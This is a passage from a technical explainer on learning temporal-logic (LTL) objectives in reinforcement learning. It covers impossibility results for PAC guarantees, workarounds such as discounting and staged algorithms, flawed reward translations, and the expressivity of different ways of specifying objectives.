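The same pair of buildings works for G ¬plant if the plant is in the cellar, because the robot then keeps the formula true exactly when it ends up in the office. For other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a trace that satisfies the formula if it repeats forever, but that can turn at any point into one that breaks the formula for good. They can also use a trace that breaks the formula if it repeats forever, but that can turn at any point into one that satisfies it for good. They prove that every formula that is not finitary has a trace of at least one of these kinds, and they use it to label the hall, the office and the cellar so that, as before, satisfying the formula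 means reaching the office.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved a related result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), showing that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee that covers every "always stay safe" rule. Yang and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it applies to each formula separately.

They also ran existing algorithms on the two-button environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to become reliable.

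An agent can still learn F office in many environments, because the important events are common enough to appear in ordinary amounts of training. But a training record with no accidents cannot certify a policy on its own, because the record would usually look the same if accidents were possible but rare.

### Ways around the theorem

Telling the algorithm more about the environment can restore a guarantee. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.1%, the algorithm can work out how many samples it needs to be confident that it has seen them all. It also helps to know how long the environment takes to settle down, or how many steps successful runs take on average. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) relies on this average, called the expected conditional distance.

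Researchers have also worked out which facts an algorithm needs. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies the case where a simulator can try any action in any state. Let B be a limit on the expected time before the robot enters a set of states that it will keep revisiting. To reach a goal, B/ε² samples per state-action pair are enough, up to logarithmic factors. In the two-button building, the robot spends 1/p steps in the hall on average, so any fixed B already excludes very small values of p.

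For a goal that the robot must visit infinitely often, such as G F dock, the number rises to about

1/p + B/ε²

where p is a lower limit on certain transition probabilities. Wagner and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do without the 1/p. A small example shows why. A robot goes round a corridor forever, and on each round a side door to its dock is open with probability p. If p is one in a million, the robot will visit the dock infinitely often, and if p is zero, it never will. B is small in both cases, since the robot is already in the states it will keep revisiting. Only a sample in which the door opens can tell the cases apart.

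A designer can also change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that a PAC guarantee is possible for any objective that depends almost entirely on the beginning of a run. For every tolerance, there must be a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps get scores within that tolerance of each other. Discounted rewards meet this condition. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 917 steps adds at most 0.01 to the return. The theorem therefore covers reward machines, and the same reasoning applies to the restraining bolt. The theorem also covers geometric LTL, a variant of the logic in which each temporal operator has a random deadline.

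Discounting makes the two-button problem learnable by reducing how much return the robot loses when it picks the wrong button. If p is one in a million, γ is 0.99 and the office gives a reward of 1, the good button has an expected discounted return of only about 0.0001. Both policies therefore count as nearly optimal, although the one that picks the wrong button always ends in the cellar.

The remaining option is to drop the limit on training time and require only that the agent eventually learn the best policy. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, do this by guessing the smallest transition probability, which is unknown. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that this probability is at least 1/2ᵏ. It then collects enough samples that, if the assumption is true, it gets within 1/2ᵏ of the best policy with a failure probability of at most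 1/2ᵏ.

The assumptions may be false in early stages but eventually become true. If the smallest probability is 0.1%, they hold from stage 10 onwards. The tolerance also eventually falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best, after which every nearly optimal policy is optimal. The failure probabilities from stage 10 onwards add up to 0.2%. The sum over all stages is finite in general, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and the algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies.

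This doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody can tell when that point has been reached. A user at stage 9 may see the same uneventful record as a user whose agent is already optimal. The method also counts how often every transition occurs, so it suits small environments better than camera-image inputs. In tests on standard benchmarks, the method found optimal policies quickly.

The result extends to all of LTL. The states from which an agent can satisfy a formula with certainty depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Once an algorithm has found those states, the remaining problem is to maximize the probability of reaching them.

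Theoretical work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly either assumed additional knowledge or dropped the time limit. Practical systems such as StructLTL and the norm-following Pac-Man agents train on discounted rewards, so their objective differs from the probability of satisfying the formula.

### How discounting reverses a preference

The difference can change which policy is best, as in the earlier example of a short but risky route. Here, one route takes the robot to its goal in 10 steps with probability 0.9, and otherwise it never arrives. Another route always gets there, but takes 100 steps. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the two are worth

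0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81 and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The agent therefore takes the fast route, although only the slow one is certain to satisfy F goal.

A discount factor above about 0.9989 gives the right order here, but no value is right for every environment. Alur and colleagues prove this for the formula F goal and any discounted reward machine. In their example, the agent chooses between two actions. The direct action reaches the goal at once or fails for good. The patient action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent may reach the goal at each step.

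The designer has to fix the rewards and γ without knowing the probabilities. If the direct action always works and the waiting state never opens, the rewards must give the direct action a higher return by some margin. Now suppose the waiting state opens with a tiny probability at each step and the direct action occasionally fails. The patient action is then certain to succeed eventually, but usually too late to affect the discounted return, while the direct action's return falls only slightly. The direct action therefore still has the higher return, although the patient action is now more likely to succeed.

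The proof doesn't depend on the reward machine having finitely many states, so it also rules out any other discounted reward that depends on the agent's history. A version of the proof for safety rules works the same way.

Average rewards avoid this problem. If the agent gets 1 for every step after it has reached the goal, its long-run average reward is the probability of reaching the goal, but it gains nothing by getting there sooner.

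However, maximizing average reward can favor the wrong policy for G F dock. A machine might give a reward of 1 for each visit to the dock. A policy that visits every second step with probability 0.9, and otherwise breaks down at the start, then averages 0.45. A policy that is certain to return every 100 steps averages only 0.01, though it satisfies the formula with probability 1 rather than 0.9. Alur and colleagues prove that, for any machine that reads only the propositions, there is some environment where maximizing average reward favors the wrong policy.

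They left open whether a machine designed for the particular environment could do better. Palasamudram and colleagues credit Le and colleagues (2024) with reducing LTL objectives to average rewards, which gave the first algorithm that converges to optimal policies for all of LTL. The algorithm solves a sequence of discounted problems with γ ever closer to 1. The user never learns when γ is close enough, so this method also has no stopping time.

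### A faulty translation and its repairs

An early attempt to turn LTL into rewards, by Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), went wrong for a reason unrelated to discounting. It started from a Rabin automaton, which reads infinite traces and has one or more pairs of state sets, one "bad" and one "good". The automaton accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the trace visits the bad states only finitely often and the good states infinitely often. The translation took one pair at a time, gave positive rewards for its good states and negative ones for its bad states, and looked for the pair with the best result.

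Consider a robot that has to settle in a red room or a blue room, written F G red ∨ F G blue. The automaton has one pair for each colour. The building has two lifts, and each is a one-way trip:

| Lift | Where it leads | Formula satisfied | Average reward, red pair | Average reward, blue pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | red 50%, blue 50% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| West | red 60%, grey 40% | 60% | 0.2 | −1 |

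With rewards of 1 and −1, the west lift scores highest under the red pair, so the robot takes it and satisfies the formula in only 60% of episodes. The east lift would have satisfied the formula every time, but sometimes through one pair and sometimes through the other, and rewards for a single pair cannot count both.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues pointed out the problem with Rabin pairs in 2019 and switched to limit-deterministic Büchi automata. Such an automaton has only one set of accepting transitions and accepts a trace that uses them infinitely often. The agent may have to signal to the automaton which alternative it has settled on. StructLTL's agent does this when it commits to staying in green, and a robot in the blue room would likewise commit to blue.

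Whenever the automaton makes an accepting transition, their reward scheme has a small probability, 1 − ζ, of ending the run with a reward of 1. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions is certain to get the reward, while a run with only k gets it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. With ζ = 0.99, this probability is 5% for five transitions and 63% for a hundred, even though both runs break the formula. The designer therefore has to set ζ close enough to 1 for the particular environment. Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) use different discount factors for accepting and other states, which need similar tuning.

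Both schemes have a setting that makes the best policy for the rewards also the best for the formula, but Yang and colleagues point out that this setting depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The schemes therefore fix the translation from formula to rewards, but the limit on learning remains. In the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) complains that methods with optimality guarantees are hard to use in practice because they need too many samples and it is unclear how to choose their key settings. Shao develops a provably optimal algorithm that needs fewer samples.

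### Wishes that do not fit the format

An agent can only pursue an objective that the user is able to write down. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying objectives by the rankings of policies that each can produce. Ordinary rewards and reward machines rank policies by expected discounted return, while LTL ranks them by the probability that they satisfy one formula. The table gives everyday versions of four of the paper's examples:

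| Wish | LTL | Reward machine | Ordinary rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee is better than tea, and tea is better than nothing | no | yes | yes |
| Use different doors in the two rooms | yes | yes | no |
| Reach the office eventually, no matter how slowly | yes | no | no |
| Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more | no | no | no |

LTL cannot rank the drinks because a formula is either true or false of a run. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, each policy produces a single run and scores 0 or 1, so a third level is impossible. For the same reason, a single formula could not guide the merchant after it had entered a dangerous area. A restraining bolt can rank the drinks because it attaches different rewards to several formulas.

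A robot moves back and forth between two rooms, starting in either with equal probability, and can leave each room by the left or the right door. The user wants it to use the left door in one room and the right door in the other, but doesn't care which is which. An ordinary reward cannot express this task. The door that earns more in the second room must be the opposite of the one the robot used in the first, but an ordinary reward cannot depend on that earlier choice. A reward machine can store the last door used, and a formula can require the robot to alternate between left and right.

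A reward machine can produce every ranking that ordinary rewards can, since a machine with a single state is an ordinary reward function. But it cannot score policies only by whether they eventually reach a goal, regardless of speed. Suppose a robot walks to the office with probability α at each step and otherwise waits. It arrives with certainty for every positive α and never arrives for α = 0, so LTL gives all positive values the same score and α = 0 a lower one. The discounted return of a reward machine changes continuously with α, so if all positive values earned the same return, α = 0 would earn it too. For example, with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the return is 0.99 for α = 0.5 and 0.01 for α = 0.0001.

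None of the three can express the threshold in the last row, because each scores a policy by averaging over its runs. If successful runs have a higher average score than failed ones, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time scores higher than one that succeeds 60% of the time. If the two averages are equal, a policy that succeeds 40% of the time scores the same as both. Subramani and colleagues show that applying a further function to a policy's average score makes this requirement expressible. The function could, for example, return 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

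It is debatable whether a user should want this threshold, because it conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which holds that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is preferred. A user with a 50% threshold is indifferent between success rates of 60% and 90%. If both options are mixed with a 40% chance of certain failure, the rates become 36% and 54%, and the user prefers the second. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such objectives are unreasonable or the axioms too strict. A limit on risk, like the ones in some shields, has the same form, and people who set safety standards may have good reasons to use one.

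The comparison covers only policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Its negative results also hold for agents with memory, because a ranking of all policies includes a ranking of these simpler ones. The comparison does not measure how hard each kind of objective is to optimize, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive kinds are intractable in general.

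A limit on probability can also require a policy that makes a random choice and remembers it. In an example by Wagner and colleagues, a robot can stay where it is or enter a passage that leads to the goal or to a trap with equal probability. The user accepts a 10% risk of the trap, so the robot should enter the passage in 20% of episodes. If it enters with any fixed positive probability at each step, it will eventually enter in every episode. It has to choose at random once, at the start of the episode, and keep to that choice. Standard Q-learning cannot represent this policy because it ends with one fixed choice for each state.
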